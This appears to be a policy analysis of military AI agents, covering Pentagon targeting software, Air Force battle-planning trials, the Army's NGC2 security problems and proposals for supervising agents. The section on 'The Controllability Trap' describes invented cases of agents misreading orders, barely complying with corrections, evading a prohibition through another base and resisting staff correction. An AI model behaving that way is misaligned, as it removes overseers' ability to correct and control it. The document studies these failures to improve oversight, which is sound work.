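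Stanley said that the software had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and on the next page that it had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region "from weeks to hours". These claims imply very different speed-ups. For example, thirty seconds is 5,760 times faster than two days, while eight hours is 42 times faster than two weeks. He may have been measuring two parts of the process, such as identifying one target and fitting hundreds of targets into a plan with aircraft and weapons, but he defined neither measure. The options "within seconds" in the release for Agent Network are closer to his first claim.

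Stanley's user figures are also confusing. He reported a four-fold increase in users during the operation and a total of over 50,000, but Mazol later said there were about 50,000 in January, before the war. The four-fold increase may have been for Central Command alone.

The testimony contains no estimate of how many targets American forces would have struck without Maven, and no error rate. The count of targets struck would be just as high if some of them had been the wrong ones.

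### From a raw report to the commander

The Pentagon has not published how Agent Network works internally. The example here is invented, and the steps are reconstructed from the release and Lumbra's description of its product.

A headquarters is responsible for a river crossing. Overnight, a drone films four trucks in a wood, a patrol reports "a small convoy" on a nearby road, and a listening post intercepts a request for fuel for six trucks. The archive also contains a two-month-old note that a farm cooperative parks its trucks in that wood during the harvest.

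| Step | Who chooses what to look at? | Who interprets it? | Who decides what to leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A staff officer tells the agents to watch for threats to the crossing | The officer | The officer sets the goal; software works out what counts as a threat | The officer, by not asking about other subjects |
| Agents scan the feeds and archives | Software, within permissions that people set | Software | Software |
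| Agents combine the reports | Software | Software decides whether four trucks and six trucks are the same convoy | Software, which may ignore the old note about the farm |
| Agents write the options: strike, keep watching, or move a unit | Software | Software estimates the risks of each | Software, which drops the options it ranks low |
| Staff check the options | Staff, mostly from what the agents supply | Staff | Staff, who can restore only what they know about |
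| The commander decides | The commander, from the options | The commander | The commander |

The fifth row is a charitable assumption, because the Pentagon has not said whether an analyst or a lawyer must examine an option before the commander sees it.

The assurance that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" is true of this process if selecting means making the final choice, which a person does in the last row. In that sense, it would be true even if software made every earlier choice. But selection in the ordinary sense starts much earlier. If the agents looked at 400 groups of vehicles overnight and presented three, software rejected 397 and the commander chose from the remaining three.

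The commander's choice among the options can only partly correct the earlier choices that produced them. Suppose the right course of action is among the options 90% of the time, and the commander recognises it 95% of the time when it is there. The commander then chooses correctly in 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of cases. Perfect judgement would raise this only to 90%. To do better, somebody has to reject the whole list or find what the agents left out.

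Lumbra offers a way to trace claims to their sources, but this helps with only some of these errors. An analyst who doubts the figure of six trucks can open the intercepted message and find that it mentions no location. Tracing claims won't lead the analyst to the note about the farm, because none of the agents' claims is based on it. To catch omissions, the headquarters would need to let staff search the discarded material. It could also occasionally give an analyst the same raw reports without the agents' options and compare the results. There is no public information on whether Agent Network allows either.

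### Initiative and interpretation

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argued in April that some agents built on language models cannot be reconciled with human judgement at all, whatever features are added (*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, 2026). The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic wrote two months before the Pentagon announced Agent Network, and her examples are hypothetical. She imagines language-model agents running Lattice, a product of the defence company Anduril that merges feeds from thousands of sensors, and notes that there is no public evidence that they do.

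Her argument can be set out in five steps.

1. Governments and scholars disagree about what human judgement over force requires, but it must at least be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. If someone asks why a strike took place, the honest answer must mention a person's judgement among the main reasons.
2. The main reasons why forces strike one target and not another lie in the intentions behind the operation and in the data about possible targets. So the people or machines that combine and analyse the data largely determine the outcome.
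3. Language-model agents that do this work take over the initiative. They decide which sensor to consult next, when the evidence is good enough and when to involve a person.
4. They also take over interpretation. They decide what an ambiguous report means, what the commander's order means and what the rules about consulting a person mean. They break the order into smaller goals and change the priority of those goals as the situation changes. Their memory of earlier events alters how they read new ones.
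5. A person at the end of this process is therefore judging material that an agent has chosen and interpreted, and that person's judgement no longer explains the outcome in the way that step 1 requires.

She concludes that militaries cannot justify using such agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. She applies the standard of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" from the draft text of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. She does not object to every military agent and accepts that human checks can reduce the risk from simpler tools such as image recognition.

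To support step 5, she compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

The comparison is good, but it also suggests a remedy. Prosecutors depend on evidence that the police have gathered and filtered, and few people conclude that prosecutors exercise no judgement. Legal systems require the police to hand over evidence that helps the suspect, and they give the suspect a lawyer who looks for it. A headquarters could similarly require agents to list the evidence against each option and assign an officer to argue against it. That would work less well if the agent doesn't recognise the evidence as relevant, as with the note about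 the farm.

Step 3 depends heavily on design. Davidovic argues that even when programmers write explicit rules about when to consult a person, a language model still has to interpret them. That is true of a written instruction such as "ask an analyst if the evidence is weak", but not of ordinary code that blocks every option until an analyst has signed it, because no language model interprets that code. She recommends such components near the end of the paper. Her argument is therefore strongest against agents that decide for themselves when to involve a person, and a platform owner can choose not to build those.

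She also answers the objection that people exercise judgement beforehand, when they design and test an agent. She replies that this judgement is too distant from the outcome when the agent makes its own sub-goals and learns from events. She is less firm about live supervision. She accepts that real supervision would satisfy some of those who want human judgement, but doubts that anyone could keep up without help from another agent, which would itself be interpreting events. Lumbra's Astrolabe, software that monitors agents, looks like an early example of such an agent.

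### What can be said for the agents

Human analysts did not read everything before they had agents. The drone analysts of 2017 watched video for sixteen hours a day and must have missed a lot. If an agent brings a commander a report that nobody would otherwise have opened, it has not replaced anyone's judgement of that report. The agent may even bring up the note about the farm. How far this helps depends on whether the agents add to the analysts' work or replace it. Stanley's remark that in Iraq and Afghanistan "scaling operations meant scaling people" suggests that replacement is part of the appeal.

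Commanders have also always worked from a short list their staff prepared, and a tired captain can leave out the note about the farm as easily as software can. Davidovic's best answer is probably that the captain is a person, so a human judgement was still among the main reasons for the outcome, and an investigator can question the captain afterwards. That difference matters a great deal to people who want human judgement so that someone is responsible, but to people who mainly want fewer wrong strikes, it matters only if the captain makes fewer mistakes than the agents.

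Nobody has published evidence on that for Agent Network. People in the industry disagree about what agents in general can do. Washington Technology quotes Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model performs only a limited number of operations for each token (the unit of text it handles) and so must make things up when a task is too complex. His argument is a weak guide to Agent Network, because an agent can process more tokens or pass a calculation to another program. Illia Pashkov, who runs the company SINT Labs and edits a publication about agents, said he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also warned of confident agents that run without "a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

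The record of earlier military AI is concerning but inconclusive. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced harm. The companion article in *The Intercept*, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), disputes AI advocates' claim that Maven made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths does not show that AI caused it, since the number of strikes or the rules for them may have changed at the same time. That early version of Maven was also very different from a network of language-model agents. A preliminary investigation found the United States at fault for a strike on a school during the war with Iran, according to a *New York Times*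 report that Davidovic cites. Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon what part AI had played.

Supporters of Agent Network can also point to the commander's approval, the safeguard that the Pentagon stresses. Its value depends on how much time the commander's staff have to check the options. If an analyst needs half an hour to read the original sources behind one option, checking one option per strike at 342 strikes a day takes 171 hours, or about 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. If the agents offer three options for each strike, it takes about 64 analysts. A force with 100,000 Maven users could find that many, but each option would reach the commander at least half an hour after the agents produced it, and the Pentagon advertises a turnaround of seconds. Many targets, such as bridges, will still be there after half an hour, but a missile launcher about to fire will not, and approval is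 most likely to become a formality in such urgent cases.

Davidovic rejects a ban on these agents as unrealistic. She wants governments instead to stop treating human judgement as the central safeguard where it can do little, because nominal approval then becomes "window-dressing" and distracts from other protections. She also wants better tests, including tests of people and agents working together, and limits on how far removed a person's judgement may be from the outcome. The tests seem worthwhile even if her main argument fails. The limits would be hard to write, because a headquarters can add a human signature at almost any step without adding much judgement.

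### What the directive on autonomous weapons covers

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Davidovic cites in its January 2023 version. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve every shot.

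The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, is normally exempt from that review. The directive lets it identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention and help prioritise selected targets, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage.

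Agent Network probably falls outside the directive, because the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and software that only recommends targets carries no weapon. A lawyer might argue that targeting software is part of the equipment a weapon needs to work. Even then, the software would probably count as a semi-autonomous function, because the commander makes the final selection. The Pentagon's assurance closely matches the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, with "select or strike" in place of "select and engage". That wording puts Agent Network in the less regulated category, whether or not the drafters intended it.

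The directive would, however, cover a system that connected the agents to a drone and let it attack their top-ranked option without waiting for a person, because that system could select and engage targets. This is less far-fetched than the June release suggests. The January strategy, as quoted by Davidovic, calls for AI agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

The directive therefore regulates the last step in the table and has little effect on the earlier ones. It requires realistic testing of weapons, for instance, but the "rigorous testing" of Agent Network is only a promise in a press release. The law of armed conflict still requires the commander, who sees the least of the raw material, to take feasible precautions to confirm that a target is military, whoever or whatever proposed it.

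*Agent Network*, an article by the Potomac Officers Club, an events company, reports that the Pentagon's deputy secretary and under secretary for research and engineering review the project's results every month. The project's leader is therefore answerable for delivering Agent Network on time. Officials have not said who would answer for a strike that went wrong because the agents left something out.

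## Human supervision of AI plans: the US Air Force trials

A commander's approval is a useful safeguard on Agent Network only if the staff can tell a good option from a bad one. The closest public evidence comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of trials held in Las Vegas since April 2025 that compare plans made by software with plans made by people. In each two-week trial, programmers write software for part of the job of a battle manager, who directs aircraft and other forces during a fight. Military crews try the software on simulated problems. The programs recommend actions but do not carry them out, so most are decision aids rather than full agents.

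### Three trials in 2025

In the first trial, crews had to work out which actions were possible and permitted for something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. According to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the crews first worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then faced similar problems with the new software. With the software, the average decision took a seventh of the time. Because of this order, part of the gain may have come from practice. The Air Force could have removed this doubt by having half the crews start with the software.

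DASH 2 focused on choosing a weapon for a given target. The developers watched crews do this unaided, then wrote programs that ranked the available weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the companies tested their code in 45-minute simulations, and the software's output often included reasons for its rankings.

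In DASH 3, crews and software produced whole courses of action, meaning plans that cover aircraft, support, fuel and timing. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

| Trial | Who took part | Time | Options | Share judged workable |
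|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Four companies and one military software team; US and Canadian crews | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid ones | Software errors about level with people's; no percentage |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Six companies and one military software team; US crews | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | 10, against 3 | Software errors about level with people's; one tool at about 70% |
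| DASH 3, September 2025 | Six companies and one military software team; US, Canadian and British crews | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | No figure published | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

The Air Force has not said how many people took part in each comparison, who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

### The general's complaint

In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the trials, told reporters that the software's plans in DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he described the errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software recommending a weapon with an infrared sensor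 in cloudy weather. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the U.S. Department of War's account of the same trial, described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both statements can be true, because people also propose plans that don't work. If people and software were each wrong 30% of the time, three human options would include about one bad one, and 300 machine options would include about 90. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

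The speed figures are harder to reconcile. The general's numbers imply that the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of options and 400 times faster per option. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told *DefenseScoop* that it was 16 times faster. He may have averaged over slower tools, or included time that the general left out.

Ohlund also estimated that correcting one algorithm would have raised a company's share of workable recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%, but the trial did not test this correction.

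### What the 97% means

Ohlund reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) that 97% of the best tool's plans in DASH 3 were workable, compared with 48% of the crews' plans. He then gave *Breaking Defense* a long list of caveats.

The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews normally work with classified performance data, but the trial used unclassified substitutes. They received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand and forgot or misremembered some of the material under pressure. The trial was therefore a reasonable test of who copes better with unfamiliar documents in a hurry, but it is much weaker evidence of how an experienced staff would perform in its own field.

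The best tool also had help from its developers, who had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a war, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the guidance or the data changed, and the comparison of one minute with 19 doesn't seem to include it.

Weather, the general's example of a missing factor, was not fully simulated in DASH 3 either. Staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the 97% figure is weak evidence that the tools had learned to deal with cloud. The improvement over DASH 2 probably came more from better-prepared data and from companies returning with experience, though the tasks also differed.

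The Air Force compared the best of several tools with people in general, which favours the software. If seven tools each produced workable plans 85% of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 93% through luck alone. The figure for people is also uncertain. If it came from 12 workable plans out of 25, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 67%. Luck alone probably does not explain the gap between 48% for people and 97% for the best tool, but the result is not a reason to expect the next tool to reach 97%. A single score also does not show how much a tool's answers vary from run to run.

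Some workable plans are better than others. Two plans may both destroy a radar, but one may risk a crewed aircraft while the other uses a drone. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three jobs in a larger trial called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes orchestration software from the Air Force Research Laboratory that passed data between different companies' tools. One tool proposed actions, another matched weapons to them and a third built the full plan.

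Errors compound along such a chain. If the errors are independent, three tools that are each right 97% of the time will all be right 91% of the time, but if each is right 70% of the time, all three will be right only 34% of the time. The Air Force has not published the share of MASH plans that were workable. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis of the data was "ongoing".

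The best available figure for people and software working together comes from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. Part of this gain may come from the week of practice. A five- to six-fold gain is close to the seven-fold gain in DASH 1, which also measured people working with software, and far below the 120-fold gain for software alone in DASH 2.

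If a task that took 55 minutes now takes ten, and the software runs for only one of those minutes, people account for the other nine. Doubling the software's speed would save 30 seconds. To get a much faster result, people would have to spend less time reading, checking and deciding.

The Air Force ran another DASH in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that researchers measured each run with and without the companies' software, but gives no results for speed or accuracy.

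### Outside the hour

The trials measured how quickly crews and software produced options for a given problem, and how many of those options the judges thought would work. They omitted or barely included several factors that determine whether a plan succeeds in war.

One difficulty is simulating an enemy who reacts. DASH 2 had a simulated opponent, but the published results cover the choice of weapon, not what the opponent did next. Ohlund said in July that the trials were "moving beyond simple, reactive scenarios" and had begun to use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. The wider Air Force has the same difficulty. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He hopes that AI versions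 of commanders and operators will help, and plans to use AI for the enemy's side as well.

Deception is another gap, since none of the published accounts mentions planted false reports. An enemy might park an inflatable missile launcher in a field, and the software might then write ten tactically valid plans for destroying it. A judge who accepts the scenario's facts would mark all ten as workable.

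The organisers put the crews under time pressure, but an hour of stress does not tire people as much as four nights of war. In the last hour of a twelve-hour shift, battle managers are most likely to accept whatever recommendation appears on the screen.

The trials also stopped before a plan's consequences could build up. Suppose a plan uses four of a base's six refuelling aircraft to support a strike on Monday. The strike succeeds, but on Tuesday the patrols have no fuel and the enemy moves through the gap they leave. To catch such problems, the Air Force would have to play out both the human and the machine plans over several simulated days.

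### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is closer than DASH to planning over days and weeks. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in March that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, had given the company Scale AI a prototype contract for planning tools at Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. The system uses several agents that criticise a war plan from different angles and point out weaknesses the planners may have missed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Here the software partly supervises people, because it checks a plan they wrote.

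Indo-Pacific Command planned to use the tools in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters staff face a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). The command tried some of them in a tabletop exercise that June. Neither it nor the Defense Innovation Unit seems to have published the results.

The only figure in circulation is a 36% cut in planning time, which Scale AI advertises on a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the same material, attributes the figure to tests by "a leading defense research organization" that it does not name. It adds that the quality of the work matched or exceeded that of control groups. But it reports that the teams were 36% faster at mission analysis, an early step in which planners work out what their orders require.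 If that step takes a third of the total planning time, the whole plan is finished about 12% sooner.

This comparison had a control group, unlike some of the DASH comparisons, and its modest gain is easier to believe than a 400-fold one. But the figure is weak evidence without the number of teams, the task or the scoring method. Scale AI itself says in another paper that pilots of AI in wargaming produce "too little comparative evidence" to guide purchasing or doctrine. A more sceptical article in Military Strategy Magazine cites experiments at the US Army War College to question whether language models are suitable for planning at the higher levels of command.

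### Too much trust and too little

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen came to DASH 3 sceptical of the software and left trusting it more, though she still called some of its plans "80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. That attitude seems healthy, because she expected to correct the plans. It is harder to maintain once approval becomes routine. Richard and colleagues warn of this danger, which psychologists call automation bias.

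Reviewers can come under pressure to approve plans when the tool that writes them is usually right. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 plans, of which 970 work and 30 do not. A reviewer catches 60% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. She therefore rejects 18 bad plans and 97 good ones, so about five in six of her rejections are mistakes. Her colleagues will soon ask her to stop rejecting plans, even though her review has cut the share of bad plans from 3% of those written to 1.4% of those approved.

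If the tool were right only 70% of the time, the same reviewer would reject 180 bad plans and 70 good ones. Her colleagues would see the value of her work, although 16% of the plans she approved would still be bad.

People can also trust software too little. *The War Zone* describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot was so convinced that an AI assistant would endanger him that he switched it off before it could help. Pairing a tool with a human supervisor is useful only if the supervisor neither accepts nor rejects everything the tool proposes.

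Recommendations are harder to judge when they fall outside a battle manager's expertise. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told *DefenseScoop* at DASH 2 that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He valued the software because it could suggest space, naval or cyber options he would not have considered, but these are also the options he is least able to check. The software's explanations gave battle managers more confidence, but this helps only if their confidence rises more for good recommendations than for bad ones.

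The Air Force could measure over-reliance directly by planting faulty plans among the software's output and counting how many the crews accept. Its scientists already study the crews on site. They collected performance and workload data at DASH 2, and a photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* shows them analysing workload data in July 2026. The published accounts give neither the workload results nor the number of faulty plans that crews approved.

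### Twenty seconds for each option

In an invented example, a missile has damaged the runway where eight fighters were about to land. An operations officer has ten minutes to choose among 30 plans for diverting them, which leaves 20 seconds for each plan.

To check a plan properly, she has to confirm that the new base has a long enough runway, the right fuel and the right weapons, that a refuelling aircraft is free, and that the route avoids friendly air defences. If each of these five checks takes 45 seconds, one plan takes 3 minutes 45 seconds and all 30 take almost two hours. She can finish checking only two in ten minutes. If options arrived as fast as the busiest tools in DASH 2 produced them, she would have 0.6 seconds for each.

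In practice she would read the first few plans and ignore the rest. The software's ranking would then largely determine the decision, which is the loss of initiative and interpretation that Davidovic warns about.

The headquarters could show her only three plans, giving her 200 seconds for each, nearly enough for a full check. Showing so few does little harm if the tool is good and its errors are independent. If each plan has a 70% chance of working, all three would fail only 2.7% of the time. But plans from the same tool often share a mistake. If the tool has an old fuel figure for the northern base, every plan that uses the base may fail, and adding more such plans would not help.

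Showing the officer the assumptions behind the plans is a better way to catch mistakes that several plans share. If the 30 plans depend on six assumptions, she can check all six in four and a half minutes and reject every plan that depends on a false one. She then has more than five minutes to compare the rest. Having the software explain its ranking is different, because a fluent explanation may contain nothing she can look up. Showing assumptions fails, however, if the software leaves one out, such as that the missile attack is over.

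A second reviewer is of limited help. If two officers divide the 30 plans between them, each plan still gets 40 seconds. If both check the same three plans and each independently catches 60% of the faults, together they catch 84%. But if either can veto a plan, they also reject 19% of the good ones, compared with 10% for one officer. Two people looking at the same screen also tend to miss the same faults, so the second officer would help more by telephoning the northern base.

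Of these remedies, listing the assumptions probably gives the most protection for the time it takes, especially when combined with a short list of plans. The Air Force could test this by giving different crews the same plans in different formats.

### Limiting unsupervised work

Supervising an agent is harder when it takes many steps without a pause, because an error may be far back in the record by the time the supervisor looks. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology wrote *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* for the Brazilian armed forces. They recommend limiting the "horizon of autonomy", or how far an agent may go without supervision, because errors build up over long tasks. They consider this limit most important for agents that suggest countermeasures or support tactical decisions.

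The proposal also varies an agent's powers by type of work. An agent doing administrative work could search and combine non-sensitive records fairly freely, but could produce only reports and analyses. An agent at a theatre headquarters could propose courses of action for the commander to approve. An agent working with a ship's sensors could give alerts and suggestions, while people kept direct control of anything that affects weapons.

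Braga and colleagues don't say how long the limit should be. At the earlier example's error rate of 1% a step, an agent has about a 10% chance of making a mistake within ten steps and about a 40% chance within fifty. A limit of ten steps lets the supervisor catch mistakes much earlier, but it takes up a lot of their time. An agent that takes a step every 30 seconds would need a check after every five minutes of work. If each check took a minute and the agent waited for it, one person could supervise six agents, with no time left for other work.

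The proposal would at least measure this drawback. It calls for a simulated joint exercise that records how often people override the agents and how long each approval takes, and reports reliability by length of task. A low override rate could mean either that the agents were excellent or that nobody was checking, but approvals that took two seconds each would suggest the latter. Braga and colleagues have not yet built a prototype.

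### *The Controllability Trap*

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a framework for military agents that includes counting the consequences of an agent's actions rather than its steps. A limit on steps treats ten database searches like ten orders to move aircraft. Subramanyam Sahoo, a research fellow at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, also argues that human control is a matter of degree and that commanders should measure it continuously. A label such as "human in the loop" treats control as something a system either has or lacks.

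The framework starts from six ways of losing control. The examples here are invented and use the agent that orders hydraulic pumps.

| Failure | Example | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it | It reads "by Friday noon" as the time the truck should leave | Average gap between intended and actual meaning |
| The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does | Told to avoid the northern depot, it buys that depot's pumps through another base | Actual change in behaviour divided by intended change |
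| The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's | It treats a road as closed after the sergeant says it is open | Largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence on any key question |
| Small permitted actions add up to something irreversible | Twenty small orders empty another base's shelves | Share remaining of a budget for irreversible actions |
| The operator's picture of the agent's work is out of date | The sergeant changes an order that the agent has already replaced | Time since the operator last confirmed a status report |
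| Agents react to one faulty agent by distrusting each other and resisting correction | Depot agents reject each other's stock figures, then the staff's | Share of agents that respond correctly and follow their orders |

Sahoo converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full control. The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(*n*<sub>1</sub>, *n*<sub>2</sub>, *n*<sub>3</sub>, *n*<sub>4</sub>, *n*<sub>5</sub>, *n*<sub>6</sub>).

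Taking the minimum prevents five good results from hiding one bad one. If the minimum is above 0.8, the agent works normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, people check it more often. Below 0.6 it may take only reversible actions, below 0.4 it needs explicit permission for every action, and below 0.2 it switches to a preset safe behaviour such as returning to base. Separate software enforces these limits so the agent can't reason its way around them. The framework also occasionally sends the agent small, harmless commands to check whether it still obeys.

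Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data, and the score falls to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the false target, but one makes only 40% of the intended change, and the score drops to 0.58. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and by minute 45 the score has risen to 0.86.

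All these numbers are made up, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration. The example shows how much the overall score depends on that calibration. The score for obeying corrections is the actual change divided by a target, and Sahoo's figures imply a target of 1 at the start of the mission and 0.6 when the drone disobeys. If the target had stayed at 1, the overall score would have fallen to 0.40 instead of 0.58, at the border of the level where every action needs permission.

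The budget for irreversible actions has a similar problem. Once an agent has used more than 40% of its budget, the remaining share is below 0.6, and so is the overall score. The agent then loses permission to take irreversible actions even if nothing has gone wrong, so a commander who sets a budget of 5 has in effect set one of 2.

An enemy could also restrict the drones without firing a shot, by feeding the framework strange data to lower the score. Sahoo recognises this risk and suggests varying the thresholds unpredictably. He also accepts that status reports, alerts and test commands may overload the operator, and suggests studying whether AI could do the routine monitoring.

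Over-reliance is a more serious problem because it can raise the score. The third measure compares the agent's confidence with the operator's, so an operator who simply adopts the agent's beliefs reduces the gap to zero, which counts as perfect agreement. The same operator can also confirm every status report without reading it. The small test commands check whether the agent still responds to the operator, but the framework has no equivalent check on the operator, such as an occasional status report with a deliberate mistake.

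## Third-party software on one battlefield system: the US Army's NGC2

The Air Force chained together tools from several companies in its MASH trial, while the US Army is putting software from dozens of companies onto one system that it intends to use in war. The system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), shows soldiers and commanders a common picture of the battlefield, and its applications, from artillery to supply, draw on the same data. The Army has to decide which companies' products to allow on it, and who is responsible for them once they start to depend on one another.

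### One data layer under many applications

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes four layers, each with its own Army program manager.

| Layer | What it does | Funding request, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Gives soldiers their tools, such as maps and planning software | $215 million |
| Data | Gives all the applications a common source of information | $140 million |
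| Infrastructure | Provides computers, storage and cloud services | $1,211 million |
| Transport | Moves data by radio and satellite | $1,742 million |

The data layer accounts for only about 4% of the money, but the applications can't share information without it. Linking every pair of 40 applications directly would take 780 connections (40 × 39 / 2). With a shared data layer, each application needs only one connection, or 40 in total. The artillery software reports how many shells a battery has fired, and the supply software can read that figure even if the two companies have never worked together.

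NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in August 2026, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Vendors probably outnumber applications because some supply only components or equipment.

The Army first tried two versions of NGC2 side by side. It gave Anduril, which makes drones and military software, $99.6 million to equip the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). Lockheed Martin built an alternative data layer for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. On 22 June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead a single data layer for both divisions. This layer combines Anduril's Lattice software with Palantir's Foundry and a data platform from the company Raft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

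The Army awarded more money in the autumn. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the first $162.8 million will extend the data layer to I Corps, which commands Army forces in the Pacific. Nine other companies will share $93.6 million for a year's work on applications, an average of about $10.4 million each, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026).

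Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called NGC2 "ready but not done". During a large test in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. The hardware overheated, and soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. Equipping the first division cost over $1 billion, and GAO found that the Army had neither a detailed long-term schedule nor an estimate of the lifetime cost.

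### The memo of September 2025

Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote an internal memo on 5 September 2025 that called for treating NGC2 as "very high risk". He thought an adversary might gain lasting, undetected access to it. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, quotes him as writing, "We cannot control who sees what."

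Any authorized NGC2 user could access all applications and data, regardless of their clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One of them had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three more, which the Army was still reviewing, each had over 200 vulnerabilities that needed assessment.

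The larger number, 600 or more, isn't necessarily the more alarming one, because automated scanners flag many weaknesses that turn out to be harmless and nobody has published how many of these were serious. The missing access controls and logs look worse, because they affected the whole system and would have made it hard to tell whether anyone had exploited the flaws. Chiulli blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

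Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for finding and mitigating such problems. In early October, he said that many issues had taken days or weeks to fix and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*).

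Palantir's reply is compatible with the memo. Chiulli was judging the platform together with everything it hosted, and that combination could be unsafe even if Palantir was right about its own part.

Garciga's reply is reassuring about the applications, but in his published remarks he doesn't specify whether the Army had restricted what each user could see or started logging their actions. Later that month, Army leaders still named identity and access management as one of the keys to NGC2, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. The Army has not published a second assessment.

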